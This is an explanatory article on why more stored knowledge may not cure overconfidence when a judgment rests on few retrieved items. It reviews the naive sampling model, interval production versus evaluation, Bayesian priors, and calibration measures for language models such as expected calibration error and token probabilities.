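# Why more knowledge may not fix overconfidence when inference draws on limited evidence

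## Calibration, stored knowledge and the evidence used for one judgment

Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers but gets only seventy right is overconfident. Psychologists have measured this in people since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers now measure it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody uses everything they know for every judgment, so it is far from clear that knowing more reduces overconfidence when the evidence used for a particular judgment stays small.

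*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) describes someone who has to estimate the population of Burma without remembering the figure. The person recalls that Burma is in Asia, and then recalls the populations of some other Asian countries, perhaps four. If asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure, the person will base it mostly on those four countries, even though they may have read about a hundred countries over the years.

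Stored knowledge is what a person holds in long-term memory, or what a language model holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Evidence at hand is what someone retrieves, receives or generates for one judgment. Ten more books about Asia would add to the reader's stored knowledge, but they would improve the range for Burma only if the reader thought of more countries when answering, or if the books had taught something else relevant, such as how widely populations differ between countries.

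### Calibration, coverage and three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of the claims that a calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, 80% are true. For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, which psychologists call the hit rate. A calibrated person's 90% intervals have a coverage of 90%. Moore and Healy (2008) report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Hansson and colleagues report that even when people give intervals they call 100% certain, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside.

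Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, complicates scoring because calibration covers only the answers someone gives. A person who skips every hard question can be well calibrated on the rest. Whether that is good depends on how many questions they skipped and whether they could have answered them.

The word "overconfidence" also covers three different errors, which Moore and Healy separate with the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, as in the narrow range for Burma. These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others.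 On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did better than others. Overprecision is more persistent than the other two errors. Researchers still dispute whether the same people tend to make all three. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence for a stable trait, while Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that the three forms share a common core.

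Overprecision is the error that matters for the question about small samples, and some popular tests can't isolate it. In one such test, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they are. Someone who is too sure has overrated both the accuracy of a belief and their performance on that item, and the data can't be used to separate the two errors. Most tests of language models have this form, with one confidence figure per answer. Questions that ask for a range separate the errors better.

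### Putting a number on miscalibration

The usual summary for language models is expected calibration error. Sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

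Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of those that are right, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose someone gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 50%, and gets three right at each level. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the 90% bin and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in the 50% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

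The error of 0.20 adds together the overconfidence of the 90% answers and the underconfidence of the 50% answers. On average, this person was 70% sure and 60% right, so their net overconfidence was 10 points, half the size of that error. Putting all ten answers in a single bin would also reduce the error to 0.10, even though the answers are the same. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that the score depends on the number of bins, and that when accuracy is high, a system that attaches the same high confidence to everything can get a deceptively good score. A model that is right 95% of the time and puts 95% on every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence figures can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

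Two forecasters can both be calibrated even if only one is useful. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to judge forecasts, compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts rain with certainty on the wet days and dry weather with certainty on the dry ones. The other forecasts the base rate, a 50% chance of rain, every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half the days that get a 50% forecast, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), distinguishes them by giving the first forecaster 0 and the second 0.25.

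The Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and the refinement part reflects what the person knows. For the ten answers above, the score is 0.29, of which 0.05 is miscalibration and 0.24 is lack of refinement. The person could have removed the 0.05 without learning anything, by saying "60%" ten times. To reduce the 0.24, they would have had to get more answers right or get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

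Calibration and knowledge are different, and a person can have either without the other. A novice who gets four answers in ten right and puts 40% on each is perfectly calibrated, while an expert who gets nine in ten right and puts 99% on each is overconfident. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that calibration is more difficult for more informative predictions, so the expert may have the harder task. Good coverage is also possible without knowledge. Anyone can reach 90% coverage on country populations by answering "between zero and ten billion" nine times and "between one and two people" the tenth time.

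### What a language model knows, and how sure it is

A language model acquires most of its stored knowledge in pretraining, when it learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The capital of Hungary is", a trained model will probably continue with "Budapest" without looking it up. The evidence at hand usually arrives in the context, the text the model receives along with the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses football's World Cup as an example. A model whose training ended before the 2026 final has stored Argentina as world champions, and a sentence in the prompt about Spain's victory can correct that.

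Larger models store more knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found that in Pythia, a family of research models all trained on the same amount of text, the share of test facts that a model could complete without help rose from 13% with 160 million parameters to 53% with 12 billion. Across 31 models from several families, the larger ones also tended to stick with the memorized answer when the prompt contradicted it, although rewording the question could change how often they did so by tens of percentage points.

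People can read about a country and later fail to bring it to mind, and language models show a fairly similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested the two separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could then complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, in different wordings and from both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the tested models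 had stored but could not recall directly.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) describes a multiple-choice procedure for each of three common ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer.

- **Token probabilities.** The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Take the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to one, and read off the largest.
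- **A stated number.** Ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer.
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** Ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output. If seven of the ten answers are B, confidence in B is 70%.

Measures of a model's confidence can disagree badly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that a set of small models scored only 16–29% on a hard test with ten options per question. Their stated confidence was 60–78 points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probabilities, so it left out much of the doubt in those probabilities. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models in seven languages and likewise found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement and then stated confidence.

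Token probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer, so they are not necessarily a model's real confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token probability was about 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence figures looked better calibrated.

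Agreement has a different weakness. Answers drawn from the same weights are not independent, so a misconception in the weights can turn up in all of them. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and then drew three more answers to each. All three extra answers supported the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence numbers were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and agreement was clearly worse at telling them apart. The sample of errors is small. The result needn't contradict the finding that stated numbers are the worst calibrated, because numbers can rank answers correctly and still all be too high.

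### Three meanings of "limited evidence"

The phrase "limited evidence" can refer to three different shortages, and more pretraining bears on each of them differently.

One is a shortage of items retrieved from memory, as with the four Asian countries. A person may have the knowledge but use little of it in the judgment. The failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues measured are the nearest equivalent in a model.

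Another is a shortage in the context, where the supplied text is short or lacks the passage that would settle the question. More pretraining doesn't add to the supplied text, though it may let the model fill the gap from memory, correctly or not. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with placeholders in place of names, so that it learned hardly any facts about particular people or places. They then gave both models passages from a Wikipedia search. Depending on the test, the ordinary model abstained on 10–13% of the questions and the model without the facts on 17–20%. The model without the facts was also better calibrated. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result is early evidence that more stored knowledge does not automatically bring more caution.

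The remaining shortage is in the training data, where a fact may appear only a handful of times. Here scale helps directly. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from very broad to very obscure, and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis they fitted

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma\bigr)$$

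where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in the training text), σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Since the two logarithms simply add, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. By 2026 the best models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, including rare ones, but they were still much worse at recalling the rare ones, often by more than 25 percentage points. For these models at least, the difficulty with facts that are scarce in the training data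 is now partly one of retrieval.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that people, and perhaps models, treat the few items they consider as representative of the whole population, so extra knowledge improves calibration only if the judgment draws on more of it. A rival view is that knowledge can compensate for a small sample, because someone who has learned how much populations vary can use that as a prior and give a suitably wide range even when only four countries come to mind. A third view attributes overconfidence mainly to incentives, so neither more knowledge nor more evidence will remove it as long as a confident guess is rewarded more than a wide range or an "I don't know".

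## The view that the small sample is the bottleneck

According to the sampling view, someone who gives too narrow a range for Burma's population correctly remembers and describes the four Asian countries in their sample. Their mistake is to assume that the rest of Asia looks like those four. In *Man as a naive intuitive statistician*, Juslin likens such a person to a statistician who has a sample but lacks the formal tools for working out how it might mislead.

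In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell apply the same idea to judgment in general. People receive a sample of information before they start reasoning about it, and flawless reasoning about a misleading sample still produces a biased judgment. For instance, people tend to rate murder as more frequent than suicide. The classic explanation is that murders come to mind more easily, but newspapers also report murders more often than suicides, so a reader who remembered every report equally well would still make the same mistake.

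A slanted sample like that one stays slanted as it grows, so reading more newspapers wouldn't help. A sample with no slant can still mislead because it is small, as Fiedler and colleagues show with runs of five trials. Suppose a treatment works nine times in ten and many doctors each see it tried on five patients. Each doctor has a 59% chance of seeing it work on all five, so most doctors who go by what they have seen will overrate it, even though they all observed correctly. The average success rate across doctors is still 90%, because the rest see it work at most four times in five.

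### How the naive sampling model works

Hansson and colleagues turned this idea into a step-by-step account of how people estimate quantities, called the naive sampling model. Juslin, Winman and Hansson set it out at greater length in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). The steps for Burma are these:

1. The person recalls a fact about Burma that can serve as a cue, such as that it lies in Asia.
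2. The cue defines a reference class of similar things, here the other Asian countries.
3. The person retrieves *n* members of that class whose populations they know.
4. The person treats those *n* countries as if they were the whole class and reads the answer directly off them.

How people use the sample depends on the question. Suppose the sample is four countries (*n* = 4) with 10, 30, 50 and 90 million inhabitants. In interval evaluation, someone else supplies a range and asks how likely it is to contain the true value. The person answers with the share of the sample that lies inside the range. Two of the four populations lie between 25 and 60 million, so the answer for that range is 50%.

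In interval production, a person is given a probability and asked for a range. They read the range off the sample's fractiles, the values below which given shares of the sample lie. A 50% interval runs from the 25% fractile to the 75% fractile. The sample is so small that these fractiles fall between items, and the interpolation rule that Hansson and colleagues use puts them at 25 and 60 million. A "100%" interval runs from the smallest value to the largest, 10 to 90 million.

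The person is naive only in the last step, where they make no allowance for sample size. None of the steps involves wishful thinking or a reluctance to admit doubt. With an unlimited sample, ignoring its size wouldn't matter, and the two kinds of question would get matching answers. With four items, a range of 25 to 60 million describes the sample accurately but describes Asia rather badly.

### Why produced intervals miss so often

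Hansson and colleagues give four reasons why the true value may lie outside a person's interval. The person can see one of these in the sample, because the remembered countries differ from each other and some lie outside the interval. Someone who sees half the sample outside a 50% interval expects to miss half the time. With a very large sample, that expectation would be about right.

The other reasons can't be detected from the sample. The first is that the target is never part of it. Someone estimating the population of Burma doesn't remember the figure, so they can draw only on other countries. Hansson and colleagues call this the constrained population and treat it as a minor source of error.

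Small samples are also, on average, less spread out than the class they come from. Very large and very small countries are rare, so a sample of four will often include neither. Statisticians correct for this when they estimate a variance by multiplying the sample's variance by *n*/(*n* − 1), but a naive sampler doesn't.

Finally, the sample is usually off-centre. If the four countries that come to mind happen to be large, the interval will be too high, and the person can't tell this from the four figures alone.

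Hansson and colleagues calculated the effect of these errors for a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a sample of four. With correct fractiles, a 50% interval captures 50% of the values. An interval that is centred on the true mean but too narrow by the expected amount captures 39%. In their simulations, the average falls to 34% once off-centre samples are taken into account.

A hand calculation roughly reproduces both figures. The middle half of a normal distribution extends 0.674 standard deviations to either side of the mean. Multiplying that distance by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is three quarters for a sample of four, gives 0.506, and 39% of the values lie that close to the mean. Strictly, the factor of three quarters applies to the variance, which would narrow the interval less and give 44%. But fractiles that follow the paper's interpolation rule lie on average 0.48 standard deviations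 from the centre, which gives 37%, so the published 39% is close enough. The mean of four values is typically off by half a standard deviation. Allowing for that error in the centre of an interval of ±0.506 gives 35%, near the simulated 34%.

### How often a new value falls within the range of a sample

For "100%" intervals there is an exact result that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Take *n* remembered values and one new value, all drawn at random from the same population, and sort them by size. The new value is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions. It lies outside the range of the others only if it comes first or last, and the probability of that is 2/(*n* + 1). So, leaving ties aside,

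$$P(\text{new value falls within the range})=1-\frac{2}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

| Items in the sample (*n*) | Coverage of their range | Overconfidence of a "100%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 | 60% | 40 points |
| 5 | 67% | 33 points |
| 10 | 82% | 18 points |
| 100 | 98% | 2 points |

It takes 19 items for the range to capture 90% of new values, and 199 items for 99%.

The formula agrees with the simulation that Hansson and colleagues ran on the 188 countries in a United Nations database. Their program picked a target country at random, took its continent as the cue, drew between three and seven other countries from that continent and computed 50%, 75% and "100%" intervals from them. Over two million rounds, the "100%" intervals based on three countries captured about half of the targets, and coverage rose with each country added. The formula also gives one half for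 three countries. It applies even though the program never included the target in the sample, because the target and the three others are together a random draw of four countries from the continent.

People do worse than the formula predicts for four items. Their "100%" intervals often contain the true value only about 40% of the time, which corresponds to an *n* of about 2.3. Their 90% intervals also suggest an *n* below four. If values are evenly spread, the model predicts that these intervals will contain the true value 54% of the time with four items and 45% with three, and Moore and Healy put the actual figure below half. An *n* of two or three is possible, since a common estimate of short-term memory capacity is four items, give or take two.

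Another possibility is that people do use about four items and that something else also goes wrong. The formula assumes that countries come to mind at random. China and India presumably come to mind sooner than Bhutan and Brunei, so a sample of famous countries would put the range too high for an obscure one.

### Why evaluating an interval is easier than producing one

The model grew out of the puzzling finding that overconfidence depends on the test format. Hansson and colleagues note that people can show almost no overconfidence on average when they choose between two answers and say how sure they are. They show only a little when they judge the probability of a statement such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants". But when they use the same kind of knowledge to produce intervals, they are extremely overconfident. A general tendency to feel too sure would not easily explain this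 difference.

The sampling explanation rests on a difference between two kinds of statistic. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), in *Calculate or wait*, point out that a sample's mean and proportions are right on average, even in small samples, while its variance and coverage are systematically off. Evaluating an interval that someone else has set requires only a proportion, because the person doesn't have to estimate the interval's centre or width. If half of the countries in Asia have populations between 25 and 60 million, samples of four will contain two such countries on average.

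A small bias remains because the target is missing from the sample. Suppose the interval is the range of three countries on a continent of 12, and a second person evaluates it by recalling other countries from that continent. The target falls inside the interval half of the time, so the right answer is 50%. Of the 11 countries that the second person might recall, three define the range and are certain to lie within it, and the other eight each have a 50% chance. The second person's average answer will therefore be 7/11, or 64%. On a continent of 50 countries, it would be 53%. The simulation likewise showed moderate overconfidence in evaluations of the "100%" intervals.

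A person can also be right on average without being calibrated. Suppose someone uses four fresh items to evaluate each of a series of ranges, and every range captures half of a large population. In every 16 answers, they will on average say 0% once, 25% four times, 50% six times, 75% four times and 100% once, although the true rate is always 50%. Their average confidence matches their average accuracy, so net overconfidence is zero, but the expected calibration error is 0.19. Hansson and colleagues measured net overconfidence. Even if evaluation removes that bias completely, individual answers based on four items will still be far too scattered.

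### The 2003 experiment and its successors

Hansson and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared producing and evaluating the same intervals, so they ran an experiment with 40 undergraduates and the same 188 countries. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Each of the other twenty received one producer's 120 intervals and rated, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely each interval was to contain the true population. The evaluators then produced their own intervals for the same countries.

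The students who produced the intervals were more overconfident than those who evaluated them (*p* = 0.004). When the evaluators switched to production, they became significantly more overconfident too (*p* = 0.002), and their intervals did not differ detectably from those of the original production group (*p* = 0.81). So the gap can't be explained by more cautious people happening to land in the evaluation group. Students also gave wider intervals when asked for more confidence, which Hansson and colleagues take as a sign that they were retrieving a spread of values and not just a best guess.

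The model predicts almost no average overconfidence in evaluation, but the evaluators were overconfident by about 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that both students in a pair may have thought of some of the same countries. If both think of China, India, Japan and Thailand, the evaluator will find all four inside the other student's "100%" interval and call it certain. This explanation is plausible, but the simulation assumed independent samples, so the experiment didn't test it. The explanation implies that evaluating your own interval, with the same countries still in mind, should help much less than having a stranger evaluate it.

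Winman, Hansson and Juslin followed this up with two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). Overconfidence again almost disappeared when participants evaluated intervals instead of producing them. The researchers then used this finding to reduce overconfidence. They proposed a range, asked the person how likely it was to contain the true value, and adjusted the range until the stated probability reached a target such as 90%. Overconfidence fell with this procedure, which never requires the person to produce an interval. Hansson and colleagues had already suggested that someone consulting a banker about next year's interest rate should name a range and ask the banker how likely the rate is to fall within it.

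Later theorists have kept this explanation. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models a wide range of human judgments as sampling, proposes that people produce narrow intervals because small samples are narrow, and that their evaluations are accurate because samples are fairly representative in aggregate. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating such models, follows Juslin, Winman and Hansson in having the simulated person stop after a fixed number of samples.

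None of this proves that small samples cause the gap. The instructions in the 2003 experiment asked for the smallest interval that met the required confidence. Someone eager to be informative might make their own interval too narrow and still judge a stranger's interval accurately. Ruling this out requires separate evidence that people work from only a handful of items, as the sampling view claims.

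### Whether people sample when asked or consult a stored summary

The account would fail if people kept a summary of their experience, such as an average and a spread, and updated it with each new case. The summary would become more accurate with every observation, and it would hardly matter how many cases came to mind when they answered. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, in *Naïve Point Estimation* (2013), tested the two possibilities against each other in four experiments that asked for single best guesses, not intervals.

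In the first experiment, 30 students learned the revenues of 60 invented companies, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, by guessing each figure and then seeing the right one. For some students, most revenues lay in the middle of the scale. For the others, most clustered at the low and high ends. The students then guessed the revenues of 60 companies they had never seen, and estimated how many of the learned companies fell into each of ten revenue bands.

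In the two-peaked group, 87% of the students filled in the bands with a two-peaked pattern, but only 7% of them guessed in that pattern for the new companies. The group placed 27% of its guesses for new companies in the two middle bands, compared with 7% for the learned ones. Many of these students were guessing values that they themselves had indicated hardly any company had.

Sampling at the time of judgment would produce this combination. Four values from a two-peaked set will often include some from each end, and their average then falls in the empty middle. Filling in the bands requires only proportions, which small samples reflect accurately on average. If people had consulted one stored summary for both tasks, their answers should have agreed.

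Lindskog and colleagues then tested other explanations, including the possibility that students who don't know a company just pick the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, the revenues were skewed towards the high end for some students and the low end for others. Their average guesses for new companies were 483 and 345 respectively, so the students were responding to what they had seen. In the third, some students could earn extra cinema tickets for guesses within 100 units of the truth, which made guessing in the middle a losing strategy. The bonus had no detectable effect, but the type of training did. Students who learned to sort companies into five categories, from "small" to "large", placed 15% of their guesses in the middle category, compared with 24% for those who had trained with exact figures.

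To compare the explanations, the researchers fitted two versions of a model to the guesses. One version drew four items from memory for each guess, and the other used everything the person had stored. The four-item version fitted better in every condition they modelled. In the first experiment, its predictions correlated 0.97 with the data, compared with 0.86 for the full-store version. Both versions needed an extra rule that the researchers hadn't foreseen. In about 28% of guesses about unfamiliar companies, the model assumes people report the lowest value in their sample, apparently because they reason that a company nobody has heard of is probably small.

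The comparison somewhat favors the four-item version. Someone who averaged everything in memory would give nearly the same answer for every new company, so scatter from any source, including carelessness, counts against the full-store version. The researchers also fixed the sample at four and didn't report how ten or twenty would have done, or test whether people's samples would shrink under a load on short-term memory.

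The fourth experiment examined the effect of learning. If people average all *N* values they have stored, the error of that average shrinks roughly as σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the values. If they average only *n* retrieved values, the error is about σ/√*n*, regardless of *N*. For a two-peaked set of 60 revenues with a standard deviation of about 389, the error is roughly 50 with all 60 values and 195 with four. Some students took tests after one, two and five rounds of learning, and the variance of their guesses for new companies did not change significantly. The version with four retrieved values fitted better after each amount of training. But only 12 students in each condition took all three tests, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

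People can form summaries, though. In *Calculate or wait*, Lindskog and colleagues gave 48 students a similar learning task, then tested their knowledge of the distribution's shape by having them fill in bands and pick the right graph out of eleven. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students scored 0.71 with the bands and 0.31 with the graphs, as one would expect if they were working from a few items. The gap was smaller among students who knew about the tests before they started learning. Students who filled in the bands first also did better at picking the graph, presumably because they could look at what they had just produced.

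The same study had mixed results on spread, the property that matters most for intervals. Asked directly how far the revenues typically lay from the centre, students who had seen the two-peaked set gave answers that were too low, as the model implies, but those who had seen the single-peaked set showed no such bias. Summing up the whole research programme, Juslin concludes that people don't spontaneously form abstract knowledge of distributions, except perhaps of their centre, and rebuild the rest from remembered examples when they need it.

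### What a larger store of knowledge changes

In the formula, coverage depends only on *n*, the number of items in the sample, and not on how many items are in memory. Someone who has learned the populations of 45 Asian countries but thinks of four when answering will produce a "100%" interval with 60% coverage, the same as someone who has learned 20 and thinks of four. Learning more increases *n* only while a person knows fewer items than they can hold in mind. If that limit is four, someone who knows three countries raises coverage from 50% to 60% by learning a fourth, but learning another forty does not raise it further.

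A larger store of knowledge helps in other ways. The person is more likely to know the answer without having to infer it. The pool can also become more representative, if the new items don't share the bias of the old ones. *Are All Data Created Equal?* notes that a strategy of waiting for the question and then sampling works well only if memory can supply enough undistorted data.

Knowledge can also supply a better cue. Someone who knows more about Burma might compare it with the larger countries of mainland Southeast Asia instead of Asia as a whole. Those countries' populations are more similar, so the interval will be narrower and its misses will usually be smaller. But if Burma is a typical member of the new class, the formula still applies. Four items still give a coverage of 60%, so the person is just as overconfident as before, despite making better estimates.

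This conclusion depends on what limits *n*, and the model's inventors have given different answers. In 2003, Hansson and colleagues wrote that sample size could reflect how little people know about a subject, and that experts are often better calibrated, presumably because they have larger samples. On that reading, learning reduces overconfidence, since a person who could draw on ten countries would reach a coverage of 82%. Hansson's 2007 thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, instead attributed the limit to short-term memory and concluded that experience as such doesn't remove overconfidence. Experiments that vary training or compare experts with novices can help decide between these versions.

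Even with *n* fixed at four, a sampler who knew how narrow and off-center small samples tend to be could widen the interval to compensate. Remembering more countries wouldn't by itself provide that knowledge.

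## The view that knowledge can compensate for a small sample

Suppose a traveler in an unfamiliar country has met four women, who are 158, 161, 163 and 166 cm tall, and wants a range that is 90% sure to include the next woman's height. The four heights are close together, so a naive sampler would give a narrow range, roughly 157 to 167 cm. But most adults have seen enough people to know that women's heights vary by more than that in any country. A traveler who uses this knowledge will give a wider range from the same four heights.

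According to the compensation view, knowledge can in general make up for a small sample. On this view, a small sample makes people overconfident only if they don't know how much the quantity varies, or know it but don't use it.

### What it is worth to know the spread

Assume that women's heights in the country are normally distributed, so 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The four heights average 162 cm.

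The naive sampler takes the standard deviation of the four heights, 2.9 cm, without correcting for sample size. It then multiplies this by 1.645 and adds and subtracts the result from 162 cm to get a range of 157 to 167 cm.

A statistician who knows nothing about human heights can still allow for the small sample. The usual correction raises the standard deviation to 3.4 cm. A factor of √(1 + 1/4) allows for the error in the average of four heights, and a multiplier of 2.353 from the *t* distribution replaces 1.645 because the standard deviation is an estimate. The range becomes 153 to 171 cm.

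An experienced judge knows that women's heights within a country have a standard deviation of about 7 cm. This judge uses the four women only to locate the middle of the range:

$$162\pm1.645\times7\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac14}$$

That gives 149 to 175 cm. It is the widest of the three ranges because these four women happen to be unusually similar in height. If the standard deviation is 7 cm, only about one sample in eight has heights this close together. The results over many samples of four are as follows.

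| Judge | Coverage of a 90% range | Average half-width, in population standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampler | 71% | 1.31 |
| Statistician | 90% | 2.42 |
| Experienced judge | 90% | 1.84 |

The 71% also comes from the *t* distribution. The difference between a new height and the average of the four, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. The naive range extends 1.645 × √(3/4) ÷ √(5/4) = 1.27 of these standard errors on either side of the average, and 71% of the distribution lies within that range.

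The statistician is calibrated but has to give a range almost twice as wide as the naive one. The experienced judge is equally well calibrated, with a range on average 24% narrower than the statistician's. The statistician would have to measure about 11 women to get a range that narrow, so knowing the spread helps about as much as seven extra measurements.

As with the population of Burma, knowing many single cases need not compensate for a small sample. Someone who has met a thousand women but thinks of only four when answering will benefit from the rest if they have left an idea of how much women vary. If Juslin is right that people don't spontaneously form such summaries, the compensation view has a problem.

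Mistaken knowledge can also do harm. If the experienced judge thinks the standard deviation is 3.5 cm when it is 7 cm, coverage falls to 59%, well below what the naive sampler achieves with no knowledge.

### Three successes in three trials

The same reasoning applies to proportions. Suppose a treatment has worked in three out of three patients. A Bayesian judge starts with a prior over the possible success rates and updates it with the three results, rather than naively concluding from the sample that the treatment always works.

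The usual choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The symmetric version has one parameter, *b*. At *b* = 1 the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally likely. Above 1 it peaks in the middle, and below 1 it peaks at both ends. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is

$$\hat p=\frac{s+b}{n+2b}$$

The prior acts like *b* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures added to the data. After three successes in three trials, the estimated chance of success is 80% with a flat prior (*b* = 1), 62% with *b* = 5, and 93% with *b* = 0.25.

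The 80% estimate is exactly right if the success rates of treatments are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that case, treatments that succeed in their first three trials will succeed in the fourth 80% of the time, and the naive judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If success rates are distributed differently, a different prior is right.

A prior makes individual estimates biased. In the earlier example of the treatment that works nine times in ten, a doctor who saw five successes would estimate 86% with a flat prior, which is closer to the truth than 100%. But the average estimate across all the doctors drops from 90% to 79%. The flat prior is wrong for this treatment and helps only on average across many treatments. If their success rates are evenly spread, it reduces the average squared error of estimates based on three trials by 40%, from 0.056 to 0.033.

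It also helps with the scattered answers that naive samplers give when they evaluate other people's ranges. In the earlier example of such answers, a flat prior reduces the expected calibration error from 0.19 to 0.125.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater built this correction into a model of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues describe someone who looks out of the window, recalls some similar days, and judges the chance of rain by the proportion that were wet. In the Bayesian sampler, the person adjusts that proportion with a symmetric beta prior, using the formula above. The fewer days they recall, the closer their answer will be to 50%.

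A prior that pulls estimates towards 50% would explain why people's probability judgments are usually less extreme than they should be. It may also explain why people sometimes rate a combination of two things, such as being a bank teller and a feminist, as more likely than one of them alone. If they can think of fewer examples of the combination, the prior will pull their estimate for it up more strongly.

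Costello and Watts had already proposed another explanation for the pull towards the middle. In their model, people simply report the proportion they count, but they misread each remembered case with some probability *d*, so that a wet day may count as dry. If the true probability is *P*, the average judgment is

$$(1-2d)P+d$$

The Bayesian sampler gives the same average when *d* equals *b*/(*N* + 2*b*), where *N* is the number of cases recalled. With three cases and a flat prior, *d* is 0.2. If all three remembered days were wet, the Bayesian sampler always gives 80%. A person with a 20% chance of misreading each day also averages 80%, but says 100% about half the time and usually 67% otherwise.

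The two explanations have quite different implications for overconfidence. A prior makes allowance for the small sample, whereas misreading is a mistake that happens to push answers in a cautious direction. Average judgments don't distinguish them, so Sundh and colleagues looked at how much people's answers vary when they get the same question again. For the Bayesian sampler, the variance of judgments with an average of *m* is

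$$\frac{m(1-m)-d(1-d)}{N}$$

In the misreading model, the numerator lacks the term *d*(1 − *d*). Ordinary slips, such as typing errors, would add to the variance and make that term harder to detect.

Sundh and colleagues analyzed four experiments, each with 59 to 111 participants. In three, participants estimated the probability of various kinds of weather on a random day in England, and in the fourth, they estimated the probability of future events such as an early general election. Participants answered each question three times. In all four experiments, the variance was lower than misreading alone would produce, as expected if people adjust their answers after sampling. The best-fitting sample sizes were about three in two of the experiments and between six and seven in the other two.

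The evidence is good for groups but weak for individuals. Only 76 of the 323 participants individually showed a significant adjustment, although simulations suggest that three answers per question are too few to detect one reliably. The estimates of sample size also depend on the method. An earlier analysis of the first two experiments gave medians of 10 and 48 cases. When Sundh and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data, the older one overestimated the sample size by 20 on average and theirs by less than one.

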